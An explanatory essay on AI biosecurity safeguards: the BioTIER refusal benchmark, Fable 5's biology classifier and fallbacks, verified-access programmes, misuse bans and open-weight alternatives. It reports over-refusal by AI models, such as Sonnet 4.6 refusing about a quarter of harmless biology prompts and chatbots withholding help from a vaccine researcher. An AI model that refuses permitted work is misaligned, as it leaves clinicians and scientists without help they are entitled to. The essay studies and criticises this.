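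Unlike the classifier in the example, a real one flags restricted subjects rather than malicious people, because there is little evidence of what anyone intends. When a vaccine researcher asks for something on the restricted list, the classifier correctly identifies the subject, even though the researcher is harmless. A provider may accept this for the few instructions that hardly anyone needs, and refuse everyone who asks for them. As the list grows to include ordinary laboratory work, more of the people refused will have a good reason to ask.

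### BioTIER

Most tests of safety count how often a model refuses dangerous requests. A model that refused everything would get full marks. BioTIER, which SecureBio released in July 2026, also counts how often a model answers harmless ones. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, describe its 542 prompts, which 15 specialists with doctorates wrote by hand. Other experts reviewed each prompt three times and had to agree before it went in. The prompts fall into three sets:

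| Set | Prompts | What it covers | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | The narrow group of subjects with the highest risk | Almost nobody |
| Biomedical DURC | 149 | Dual-use research of concern | Verified scientists |
| Related Biology | 144 | Harmless biology, including questions close to the boundary | Everyone |

Marshall and colleagues would go further and remove the first set's subject matter from training data. BioTIER sorts the questions people might ask, whereas the Biosecurity Data Levels sort data by what a model could learn from them.

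The researchers tested 52 models from 10 developers and gave each model every prompt ten times. If the provider's filter blocked a request, they counted it as a refusal. Otherwise, three smaller AI models voted on whether the reply contained the substance of what was requested. Partial answers and answers with warnings counted as answers. Replies that offered only general or related information counted as refusals. The three judge models agreed about 96% of the time.

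For members of the public, the right result is to refuse the 398 prompts in the first two sets and answer the 144 in the third. The least cautious model refused only 5.6% of the restricted prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the most, at 96.4%. Most models answered more than 98% of the permitted prompts, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%, the lowest share of all. Marshall and colleagues ran four of the models again on 2 July, a few weeks after the first test:

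| Model | Restricted prompts refused at first | Restricted prompts refused in July | Permitted prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | Not repeated | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% | 86–89% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% | About 95–98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% | About 98% or more |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% | About 98% or more |

### What BioTIER shows about the trade-off

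Gemini 3.1 Pro provides the best evidence that a developer can restrict more without blocking much more harmless biology. It refused 28 percentage points more of the restricted prompts (about 110 prompts) in July than in the first test, while the share of permitted prompts it answered changed by no more than about 2 points. None of its refusals in the first test came from a filter around the model, but nearly all of them did in July. Google had apparently added or switched on a filter after releasing the model, and that filter distinguished restricted prompts from permitted ones in cases where the model alone had not.

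The trade-off reappears among the strictest models. Every model that refused more than 90% of the restricted prompts also refused more than 10% of the permitted ones. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* calls the trade-off "real but bounded" and predicts that a better definition of the boundary will reduce it.

The pattern of mistakes supports this view. Sonnet 4.6 refused about 34 of the 144 permitted prompts on average, and its refusals clustered near the boundary. SecureBio deliberately included many such prompts, with 10 of the 24 themes in the permitted set covering subjects such as virology, biosafety and the general history or nature of bioweapons. The model would presumably refuse far fewer questions from a typical biology student, but people who work in biosecurity routinely ask questions near the boundary.

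BioTIER also leaves out some of the harm that refusals do to legitimate research. A model gets credit for refusing the 149 prompts in the middle set, although SecureBio thinks verified scientists should receive answers to them. These make up more than a third of the restricted prompts. A virologist who couldn't prove their identity would find a model with a perfect score unhelpful for much of their work, and BioTIER would not count this as over-refusal.

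The developers don't agree on which prompts their models should refuse. Only 10 of the 398 restricted prompts drew a refusal from every model in at least seven of ten tries. Anthropic's models were more likely than others to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones. Almost every developer missed one high-risk theme, which Marshall and colleagues don't identify, and most models answered every prompt in it. That theme also accounted for more than 40% of the restricted prompts that the four strictest models answered. These models recognised nearly everything else, so most likely their developers had never told them to restrict that theme. A clearer list of what to restrict might fix this more easily than a better classifier would.

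### Refusals are not harm prevented

BioTIER records whether a model supplied the kind of information a prompt asked for, but Marshall and colleagues did not check whether that information was correct or whether anyone could use it. A confident but useless answer gets the same mark as an accurate and detailed one, so the rise in Gemini's refusals doesn't mean that it became 28% safer. A weak model that rarely refuses may therefore be less dangerous than a strong model that occasionally fails to refuse.

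The prompts were also single, direct questions. Marshall and colleagues did not test long conversations or deliberate attempts to get past the safeguards, and they don't report results in other languages. A high score shows that a model usually declines when asked plainly, but not how it would respond to the determined people the safeguards are meant to stop.

BioTIER also doesn't measure any of the three conditions that must hold for a refusal to prevent harm: the person asking intended harm, the answer would have helped them cause it, and they couldn't get the same help elsewhere. If a curious student gives up after a refusal, for example, the refusal has prevented no harm.

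SecureBio plans to grade the quality of the answers, which would at least separate accurate help from nonsense. To find out how much a safeguard changes what people can do, researchers would still need trials like the one Hong and colleagues ran with novices, but comparing a restricted model with an unrestricted one.

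## What restriction costs clinicians and researchers, and whether verified access repairs it

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with almost all of biology blocked. The company expected the block to frustrate many people who asked harmless questions, and it did. Two months later Anthropic unblocked much of everyday medicine, and it has since begun to give vetted scientists access to some of the rest. OpenAI has built similar programmes. Whether these programmes make up for the restrictions depends on how much clinicians and scientists lose without access, and on who can get it.

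### Fable 5's first two months

Anthropic released the same underlying model in two versions. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems or provide infrastructure, and Fable 5 went to everyone else. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes how Fable 5 handed certain requests about biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and the copying of AI models to Claude Opus 4.8, which lacked the reasoning ability to complete the riskiest ones. With this fallback, as Anthropic calls it, the user still gets a reply, but from a weaker model.

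Anthropic had promoted Fable 5 as a tool for drug discovery and scientific research. According to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*, AI researchers objected as soon as they learned that questions about biological and chemical research would go to an earlier model. The restriction therefore particularly affected the scientists with the most reason to want Fable 5.

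American export controls interrupted access soon afterwards. HLTH's *Anthropic Launches Claude Science and Restores Access to Claude Fable 5* (2026) reported that by early July Anthropic had restored both versions and launched Claude Science, a workbench for researchers that runs on existing models such as Opus 4.8 and requires no special permission. Biologists could still work with AI, but researchers in most other fields had a better model.

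Harmless requests kept setting off the safeguards, and some users' sessions stopped in the middle of a task. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that the blocking became a running joke, and that one observer complained after the August change that Fable 5 still wouldn't explain how babies are made. The complaints are consistent with the very high refusal rates researchers measured when they tested the model on biomedical questions.

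*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains why the company released the model with a crude classifier that blocked nearly all of biology. Anthropic had already judged that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Waiting for a precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months, so Anthropic used the crude one to let people in other fields start using the model.

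How much biologists lost depends on the comparison. They lost nothing compared with the previous month, since they could still use the older model, or compared with a delayed launch, which would have kept Fable 5 from everybody. But compared with programmers or lawyers, who got the stronger model at once, biologists fell behind by however much Fable 5 would have improved their work. Anthropic's defence is convincing for a block of a few weeks, but less so the longer the block lasts, because a precise classifier is then no longer imminent and biologists have a lasting disadvantage.

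### What the August rewrite opened

Anthropic announced a new classifier on 7 August. Its staff had rewritten the rules to describe harmless uses in much more detail, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products.

Patients and students gained the most, because Fable 5 could now usually interpret laboratory results, discuss symptoms and teach biology. Anthropic said healthcare professionals would also get more help with clinical tasks. Requests it considered dual-use, including those about virology, toxicology and molecular design, still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. The company said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

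Toxicology is also a branch of medicine, and the announcement doesn't say how the classifier would treat a poison-centre doctor's question about whether a dose is dangerous. If the question triggers a fallback, the doctor still gets an answer from Opus 5. That may be good enough for a common painkiller, but the better model would be most useful for a rare poison or an unusual combination, where the doctor is less able to spot a mistake.

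Anthropic describes a safety margin next to the dual-use material, where the classifier by design blocks requests that are very probably harmless, and a weaker model answers instead. At launch, this margin covered most of ordinary biology. The August version narrowed it but did not remove it, so a few patients and students will still get the weaker model for harmless questions.

### What the 85% leaves out

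The 85% figure counts fallbacks, which a classifier can reduce either by blocking fewer harmless requests or by missing more dangerous ones. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but its announcement does not include the rate of missed dangerous requests.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old classifier caused 1,000 fallbacks, 100 of them for requests Anthropic wanted to block. An 85% cut leaves 150 fallbacks, whether or not the new classifier still catches all 100 of those requests. If it does, mistaken fallbacks have dropped from 900 to 50. If it catches only 60, 90 fallbacks are mistaken, and 40 requests that Anthropic wanted to block reach its most capable public model.

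The announcement doesn't give the starting rate either. Users would barely notice an 85% cut if fallbacks were already rare, though the complaints suggest they were not. Nearly all of the improvement could also come from lifting restrictions on everyday medicine, in which case a virologist might notice no change.

### What a fallback does to research

A scientist who gets a fallback answer loses the difference in quality between the two models, though for an easy question there may be no difference. Anthropic's later figures give a rough idea of the gap. *Claude Mythos 5.2*, an Anthropic product page current in November 2026, reports that the public Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks, while Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer restrictions, scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. The loss of 0.7 percentage points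 is small, but it is averaged over the whole test, and a scientist who works entirely on restricted subjects would lose much more.

Protein design is one of those subjects. On Anthropic's test of it, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, and the less capable Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. Mythos 5.1, which only vetted organisations could use, had scored 79.1%, so Opus 5.5, from a cheaper class of model, overtook it within weeks. These are the company's own tests, but they suggest that safeguards limit protein designers more than lack of access to the largest model does, since Opus 5.5 could do most of the work if its safeguards allowed it.

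The same figures raise a problem for fallback as a safety measure. Handing a dangerous request to a weaker model protects people only while that model is too weak to help, and the weaker models are improving quickly. Once they can help, protection will depend on their own safeguards, and biologists will get refusals instead of slightly worse answers.

A classifier that switches models halfway through an analysis also creates a problem of method, because the scientist has in effect changed instruments during the experiment. IntuitionLabs, a vendor that writes about AI in the life sciences, advises researchers to record the exact model and every fallback, and to repeat important analyses. The advice is sensible, but it creates extra work that falls only on researchers whose subjects trigger the classifier.

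### A vaccine researcher's account

One scientist has described how a restriction affected their small laboratory, which works with phages (viruses that infect bacteria). After Lassa fever resurged in Nigeria, the federal government called on researchers to develop vaccines. The scientist wanted to respond, and asked three chatbots to guide them through an established method for designing vaccine components on a computer, taking into account the genetic diversity of the strains circulating in the country.

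The scientist reports that ChatGPT and Claude treated parts of the request as sensitive and withheld information. A third chatbot, DeepSeek, helped, and the scientist now has designs ready to test. The scientist supports biosecurity safeguards in general, but worries that companies write rules for the whole world that most affect researchers studying endemic diseases in poorer countries.

This is one person's report, and it omits the exact questions, the model versions and the replies, so readers can't tell whether a filter misfired. The filter may well have worked as intended, because Anthropic deliberately restricts virology, which includes questions about selecting sequences from a dangerous virus. In that case, a more accurate classifier would not have helped this scientist, because the rule itself was the obstacle. Companies offer verified access for this situation.

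### The companies' access programmes

OpenAI offers several routes to access. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is an application to use its general-purpose models in biology. OpenAI's *Request access* sets out the conditions for previewing GPT-Rosalind, a separate model for life-sciences research that the company introduced in April 2026. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a scheme for defensive projects that OpenAI added in May. Anthropic's equivalent is the Life Sciences Verification Program.

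| Programme | Who may apply | What the company checks | What opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Access for Biology Research (OpenAI) | Organisations | The applicant's identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and whether the research fits the organisation's mission | General-purpose models, for the biology work described in the application |
| GPT-Rosalind preview (OpenAI) | Institutions doing research with a clear public benefit | A government identity document, business details, oversight of misconduct, and security | OpenAI's most capable model for life-sciences research |
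| Rosalind Biodefense (OpenAI) | Qualified teams anywhere in the world | Whether the team is trustworthy and the project has a clear public benefit | Sponsored use of GPT-Rosalind, with help at launch |
| Life Sciences Verification Program (Anthropic) | Life-sciences professionals, through vetted organisations | The organisation, and how it uses the model | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards |

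Verified users still face limits. OpenAI says that under a related special-access scheme, its models may give more detailed answers on dual-use subjects but will still block anything associated with weapons. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), the company's plan for biological resilience, also excludes dangerous gain-of-function research as the US government defines it. A European flu laboratory could not use this route to plan such an experiment, even if its own regulator had approved it.

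OpenAI's biodefence partners include Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which develops screening for DNA orders. Another is CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development and was responding to an Ebola outbreak when OpenAI announced the programme. A powerful model could plausibly do good at these organisations, but an AI company could also easily identify them as legitimate, so their admission is little evidence of how the programme would treat an unknown applicant.

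Anthropic's access programme began well after the restriction it was meant to relieve. On 27 August, eleven weeks after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic said it was setting up access for life scientists in partnership with the American government and had enrolled its first participants. In the same announcement, it offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, but limited those in biology and chemistry to the weaker Opus models. According to IntuitionLabs, the verification programme was still invitation-only in early September. By November, life scientists could apply.

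Earlier, in the summer, Anthropic had offered grants for research on rare diseases and said that projects likely to trigger its biology classifiers might be eligible for exemptions. One of its examples was a small non-profit that studies disorders affecting fewer than 1 in 50,000 births. So Anthropic was willing to open its models to a small organisation after reviewing its project, but the scheme closed to applications at the beginning of August.

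Google DeepMind's plans are less definite. It has said it will look to provide a new British laboratory with trusted access to Gemini and its specialised science models.

### Who is liable, and who can appeal

OpenAI's Trusted Access programme requires a customer to compensate OpenAI if someone uses the customer's access in breach of the programme's terms and a third party then makes a successful claim against OpenAI. Suppose a university researcher lends a login to a visitor, who uses it for work outside the approved project and injures someone. If the injured person won damages from OpenAI, the university would have to cover the damages and reasonable legal fees. The clause sets no upper limit and exempts only government bodies that the law forbids from accepting such a duty.

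A good argument for making the institution responsible is that OpenAI sees only the text that passes through its models, while a university can supervise its staff and knows who has left. But a university's lawyers may advise against signing an unlimited promise, however harmless the research. A charity with six employees could lose everything because one of them was careless, a risk that a pharmaceutical company can insure against.

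Customers also have little protection against OpenAI's mistakes. The company may suspend or end access without a refund if it decides "in its sole discretion" that this is necessary, and the published terms don't mention an appeal. It can also change the terms by posting new ones with reasonable notice. Customers must report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. An institution that doesn't get access to GPT-Rosalind is told only that it may be eligible later.

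Anthropic's page for Mythos 5.2 doesn't describe an appeals process or state who is liable for misuse. Anthropic's decisions are final and binding under the rules of its separate research-credit scheme, which includes a biosecurity assessment. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* states that running into a block is not in itself a violation, which matters to a scientist who might otherwise avoid asking a legitimate question for fear of losing the account. But Anthropic can limit or close an account when it suspects a violation.

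These arrangements fall well short of the guaranteed deadlines and independent appeals that Bloomfield and colleagues want for restricted biological data. A company may reasonably refuse to explain exactly why it found an application suspicious, since the explanation could help later applicants deceive it. It could still let an outside panel see the reasons in confidence and overturn bad decisions.

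An outside panel would also help with a conflict of interest. *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, a Reuters report in Business Standard, describes the company's new laboratory, which a spokesperson said was not specifically for drug discovery, and its plans to run its own drug programmes. Anthropic's head of life sciences says the company will do early-stage work in areas that traditional drug companies find financially unattractive. That focus reduces the overlap with large competitors, but not necessarily with academic groups and small non-profits, which often study the same neglected diseases. A company that decides which outside scientists may use its best biology models, while using them itself, should expect rejected applicants to be suspicious even if it judges every application fairly.

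### A British laboratory with access built in

Governments can also negotiate access for scientists. In October 2026 the British government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit that will use advanced AI to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. According to the announcement, reprinted in the St. Kitts Nevis Observer, the funding is £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic.

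The companies are contributing mostly their own products. OpenAI will supply £100 million in computing power and model credits, with trusted access through Rosalind Biodefense. Anthropic will supply up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. The lab can't spend these contributions, which make up as much as two-thirds of the advertised total, on microscopes or salaries, and the companies largely set the prices used to value them. The access may be worth more to the lab than the credits, because the lab couldn't get it with money alone.

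The lab will work with public bodies such as the UK Health Security Agency, with universities and with the life-sciences industry. This could solve part of the verification problem. Staff at a public laboratory already know many of the country's scientists and can judge better than a company in California whether an unfamiliar research group is real. If the lab could vouch for outside researchers, a small British research group might get access without having to satisfy each AI company separately. The announcement doesn't include such a route. It names the lab's partners and leaves the details of its scientific advisory committee for later.

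The arrangement also depends on the companies' goodwill. A government that relies on donated access to develop vaccines may find it harder to regulate the donors, and would have to find a replacement if one withdrew during an outbreak. Countries without Britain's money or close relations with AI companies are unlikely to be offered the same terms.

### Who is left out

Some applicants will fail even though nobody suspects them of anything. OpenAI wants institutions to have channels for reporting misconduct, a named person in charge of overseeing access, and controls against malicious insiders. One example it gives of these controls for Trusted Access is "separation of duties for privileged roles". A large hospital already has all of this. In a laboratory with a professor and two students, the professor would have to oversee access and investigate misconduct while also being one of the main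 users.

Independent clinicians have a similar difficulty. OpenAI lists clinical work among the approved uses, but it contracts with organisations, and a doctor who works alone has no one to divide duties with. Anthropic says its programme is for life-sciences professionals, so it is unclear whether a hospital toxicologist qualifies. Most clinicians need verification less since the August change, because Fable 5 will help with much of their work without it. Those who treat poisoning or unusual infections are the most likely to need it.

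Anthropic handles individual applicants better in cybersecurity than in biology. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes three tiers of access for security work. An individual researcher with a record of reporting software flaws may qualify for the first tier, and Anthropic aims to answer those applications within a few days. A company could admit individual biologists or doctors to an intermediate tier on similar evidence, such as publications and professional registration.

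Anthropic has also published tests of what its cybersecurity access tiers allow. It had Claude Opus 5.5 make 50 attempts at simulated cyber operations. Without verified access, the safeguards blocked every attempt at the first request. In the first tier, which is meant for defensive work, 4 attempts succeeded. In the second, which allows simulated attacks on systems the user is authorized to test, 34 succeeded. The low figure for the first tier is probably deliberate, since defenders don't need most of what the test measures. With similar published results for biology, a vaccine researcher could judge whether applying for access was worth the trouble.

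Privacy concerns may keep some medical users out. Organisations that use Mythos models must normally let Anthropic keep their conversations for 30 days to check for misuse. A hospital may not be allowed to send patient records on those terms, and a drug company may not want to send unpublished compounds. Anthropic is developing a system that would run the checks on data in the customer's own storage. In the meantime, some cybersecurity customers that are already exempt can remain so for Mythos 5.2, but the product page doesn't mention an exemption for biologists.

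Scientists in poorer countries face most of these obstacles at once. Rosalind Biodefense is the most promising route for someone like the Lassa researcher, because it is open worldwide, covers the cost of the model and seeks projects on epidemic preparedness. But the researcher would have to hear about the programme, find someone at the institution willing to sign for it, and convince reviewers who may never have heard of that institution. The government's call for vaccines might close before an answer came. Anthropic's free subscriptions reduce the cost of access, but only laboratory leaders at universities or non-profit institutions can register for them.

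A company that approves most applications for verified access may still exclude most of the scientists it has restricted. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of these scientists work for eligible organisations of similar size, that half of these organisations apply, and that the company approves 90% of the applications. Verified access then reaches 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 32%, of the scientists. Approving every application would raise this only to 35%, while getting every eligible organisation to apply would raise it to 63%. Shorter forms, a limit on liability and a trusted local sponsor could therefore help more than lenient reviewers.

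### What credentials can't settle

Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026 suggests that a credential often doesn't show what someone intends to do, which makes it harder to justify giving more people access. Business Standard summarises five cases from the report in which Anthropic thought people's use of Claude could support the development of biological weapons and banned their accounts.

Two cases involved research grant applications. One proposed experiments that could make a virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. The application described the researchers as civilians, but Anthropic linked the work to a military research institute. Anthropic's classifier had blocked the request. The other application was for research on how a family of viruses evades immunity, at a state-associated laboratory equipped to handle dangerous pathogens. The classifier did not block it,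 and Claude Opus 5 prepared the whole application, including the hypothesis, experimental design and statistics, in about an hour.

In a third case, a researcher outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on bird flu in animals. Anthropic acknowledged that such research can help scientists recognise natural strains that might cause a pandemic. The other two cases concerned toxins. One researcher was building an AI system to design possible painkillers and antidepressants from venoms, but the system also covered targets that could cause paralysis. Another was redesigning toxins on a computer, mostly for stated medical purposes, as part of a national public research programme.

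Four of the five cases involved a state or public research body. Checking names and affiliations might have exposed the military connection in the first case. In the others, it would probably have confirmed that a real scientist was doing real research with official support, which is what such checks are meant to establish. It could also have revealed that some of the users were in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models, and the company banned the venom researcher for breaking its regional restrictions. Those restrictions are based on location, so a well-meaning scientist in an excluded country can't get access by showing credentials.

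The cases also don't establish that anyone intended harm. Anthropic didn't disclose the institutions, countries or techniques involved, so outsiders can't check its judgement, and Reuters noted that the findings met some scepticism. In the fifth case, Anthropic took vague wording in the researcher's progress reports as a sign of concealment, but scientists are also vague when they hope for a patent or fear a rival. Anthropic may have interrupted a weapons programme or closed the account of someone looking for a painkiller. It also said that the cases don't mean Claude is making biological threats imminent.

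In a separate review, Anthropic looked at 30 days of activity linked to institutions in what it considers adversarial states and identified about 35 research efforts. Most were civilian science, and some had dual-use potential. Excluding all of them would have stopped a lot of ordinary research to prevent an unknown, and possibly very small, amount of harm.

The bird flu case is better evidence for restricting models than for verifying users. Anthropic's classifiers kept the researcher from using its more capable models, and the company estimates that the weaker ones gave only limited help, mainly with data analysis and study design. If that estimate is right, the restriction reduced the danger without anyone having to judge the researcher's intent. But it would have reduced the benefit just as much if the researcher was trying to prevent a pandemic.

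Anthropic concludes that safer access needs both strong filters and programmes that verify who researchers are and whether their work is legitimate. To judge legitimacy, an AI company has to rely largely on other people's decisions, such as a funder's grant, a biosafety committee's approval or a government's permission to run a secure laboratory. Verified access can be no more reliable than these ordinary research controls, which work reasonably well against an impostor or a reckless student. But a government that wants a biological weapon can give its own scientists the funding and all the approvals.

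## Whether restriction works when other models answer

A person who fails a company's checks can ask a different model. The scientist who wanted to design a Lassa vaccine got help from DeepSeek after ChatGPT and Claude withheld information. An attacker could do the same. Models differ widely in what they refuse, and SecureBio found that even the most cautious open-weight model refused less than half of SecureBio's prompts on dangerous subjects. Critics of special handling conclude that one company's refusal inconveniences honest scientists without protecting anyone.

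The conclusion that refusals prevent no successful attacks assumes that every attacker who is refused switches to another model, and that the other model helps just as much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leading hosted model would make 10 more of every 1,000 attempts succeed if it answered freely, and that an open-weight model would make 6 more succeed. If every attacker switches, refusing still prevents 4 successful attacks. If only half switch, the open-weight model adds 3 successes, and refusing prevents 7.

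### How good the alternatives are

In 2026 RAND tested several open-weight models for biosecurity risks. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, said in a RAND interview that the models' capabilities were "quite comparable" to those of frontier models, the most advanced available. The team also concluded that capable users can cheaply remove the safeguards on open-weight models. Guerra did not name the models or give scores, so "comparable" could mean a few weeks behind or most of a year.

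Other evidence also suggests the gap between open and closed models in biology is small. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI tested its open model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. On questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology, it scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and the leading Chinese open models did about as well. But this is a single test, and the leading models may have scored similarly because it is poor at measuring the differences between them.

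The non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and cybersecurity tasks, as reported in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks.

A much smaller comparison shows how easily a scientist can switch models. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), a researcher describes asking several models about a technique that helps laboratories identify infections in patients' samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. A molecular biologist graded the other answers, giving 85% to two open models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 75% to Claude Opus 5. The open models ran at their highest effort setting, and at the lower setting used for Opus 5, Kimi K3 also scored 75%. One question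 isn't enough to rank the models, but DeepSeek's answer took less than four minutes and cost five cents.

Better safeguards for open models might eventually weaken the objection. Protection from filtering the training data lasts longer than protection from teaching a model to refuse. Chan and colleagues describe a way of altering a genome model's files so that retraining restores less of its restricted knowledge of viruses. Guerra is unsure whether anyone will ever build safeguards that fully resist tampering.

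### How long a restriction lasts

Restricting a model delays access to its abilities until an open model matches it. A May 2026 analysis by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that since January the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. With that gap, restricting the leading model would delay access by about four months.

That average covers many kinds of task, and the gap varies by task. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months as of October 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute had earlier estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch also found a gap of about seven months on a furniture assembly test. The closest figure for biology is SaferAI's "few months", which comes from one model and also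 covers cybersecurity.

All of these estimates may be too short. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and finds that public tests underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. A similar correction to Epoch's average would give nearly eight months. The same analysis warns that outside companies sometimes run open models badly, which makes the gap look larger than it is.

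The table applies both delays to models whose release prompted extra precautions for biology. The dates are rough because Epoch measured the gap only from 2026 and any one ability may spread faster or slower than the average.

| Restricted model | Release | Open equivalent after 4 months | Open equivalent after 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 |
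| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2025 | April 2026 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | October 2026 | February 2027 |

Under either assumption, other models have now caught up with those that first led companies to take precautions in 2025. Refusing a beginner the kind of help those earlier models could give therefore makes a difference only if the beginner doesn't switch to another model.

Supporters of special handling reply that the strongest models matter most because new dangers will appear in them first. Guerra told Axios that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed" (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026). A columnist in Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI*, who considers a ban on open models futile, also thought in July 2026 that Chinese open models could not yet do much damage. If both are right, restrictions on the newest models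 still withhold abilities that nobody can download, and special handling should focus on those.

Restriction might also widen the gap in biology. A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of the apparent progress of Chinese models rests on capabilities extracted from American ones. Developers can extract capabilities by training a model on another model's answers. If the American model refuses questions about dangerous biology, its answers contain less of that material to copy. But developers can also train on the published literature, and some experts question how much copying has contributed to the best Chinese models.

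### What a few months are worth

The value of a delay depends on how much harm the model would do each year once anyone could run it. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, an essay on an internet forum, guesses that open models that could significantly help amateurs with biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, mostly because of a small chance of a catastrophe. On that guess, a four-month delay would prevent about 33,000 expected deaths (100,000 × 4/12). If the expected harm were only 100 deaths a year, as in the earlier illustration, the delay would prevent about 33. The saving occurs only once for each dangerous ability, since the harm begins when the delay ends.

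The essay does not treat its own figure as decisive. It argues that open models also help researchers make later, more powerful AI systems safer, and that this effect could easily be larger.

Some useful work can be done in four months. Chan and colleagues suggest giving defenders early access to the strongest models, improving surveillance for new pathogens and quickly testing new biosecurity technology. Moderna gave its vaccine to the first volunteer about two months after the virus's genome was published, but scientists already knew which virus they were fighting.

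RAND (2026) warns that some of the safeguards it recommends will take years to build. A four-month delay is too short for that, so it is most useful as a warning. A company that tests its strongest model in private can tell governments roughly what open models will be able to do in about four months, if it tests for biological risk promptly and shares what it finds.

### People who don't switch

Some people will give up after a refusal. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says many users are likely to lack the skill or incentive to remove an open model's safeguards, but highly motivated users remain a concern. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says running and retraining the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced attackers.

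That barrier is lower for someone who only wants answers, because commercial services run open models for anyone who pays. DeepSeek's five-cent answer came through one of these services. The services could apply their own classifiers and account checks, so people who use open models aren't always unsupervised. Someone who runs the model privately avoids those checks but needs suitable hardware.

Inconvenience probably deters curious or impulsive people more than committed ones. It is therefore a stronger reason to restrict instructions for self-harm, where a short delay can let a crisis pass, than to restrict help with an attack that a group has planned for months. However, such a group may still be incompetent, and losing access to the best model could set it back more than it would a professional, for whom the model is only one source of information.

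Companies that host models can also notice suspicious use. Anthropic banned and reported the accounts described in its September misuse report, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Nobody could have done this if the users had run an open model on their own computers.

Refusing requests can make misuse harder to detect. An attacker who is refused from the start may switch to an open model, where the company can no longer monitor them. But if the company answered more freely to keep watching, it would be helping people it suspected. A reasonable compromise is to give general information, refuse the most dangerous details and review repeated attempts, though this still produces false alarms because such misuse is very rare.

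### RAND's four lines of defence

RAND published a wider strategy in August 2026 on the assumption that no single safeguard will hold. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), a podcast, Guerra discusses its focus on worst cases, meaning outbreaks at least ten times the scale of COVID-19. The strategy therefore has little to say about poisonings or overdoses. Its nine measures fall into four lines of defence:

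| Line of defence | RAND's measures | Where special handling fits |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Three, including safeguards for open models and managed access to sensitive AI tools | It provides most of this line |
| Materials | One: wider screening of products and customers | It can refuse help with deceiving suppliers, but suppliers do the screening |
| Detection | Two: monitoring the use of AI models, and sharing warning signs | It works on hosted models only |
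| Response | Three: early warning, attribution of attacks and rapid response to outbreaks | Verified access can give defenders stronger models |

Model safeguards and deterrence work against different attackers. Guerra thinks a model's safeguards might stop a person acting alone but would not slow a sophisticated state weapons programme. A state can train its own model and employ its own scientists, so RAND proposes deterring it by making an attack less likely to succeed and easier to trace. Deterrence may do little against a person who doesn't expect to survive.

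Combining evidence from different companies could reveal misuse that no single company would recognise. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* summarises RAND's example of someone who questions several models, approaches several DNA suppliers and buys materials from separate vendors. Because each company sees only one ambiguous event, RAND wants a central system for sharing such signals. This system would also collect a great deal of information about innocent scientists, so it would need strict limits on who may search it and what happens after a match.

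The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) also concludes that company safeguards are not enough. It recommends that the government give AI developers information about biological threats, and that developers give federal agencies access to advanced models. Both proposals would better inform decisions about special handling, but neither would stop an open model from answering.

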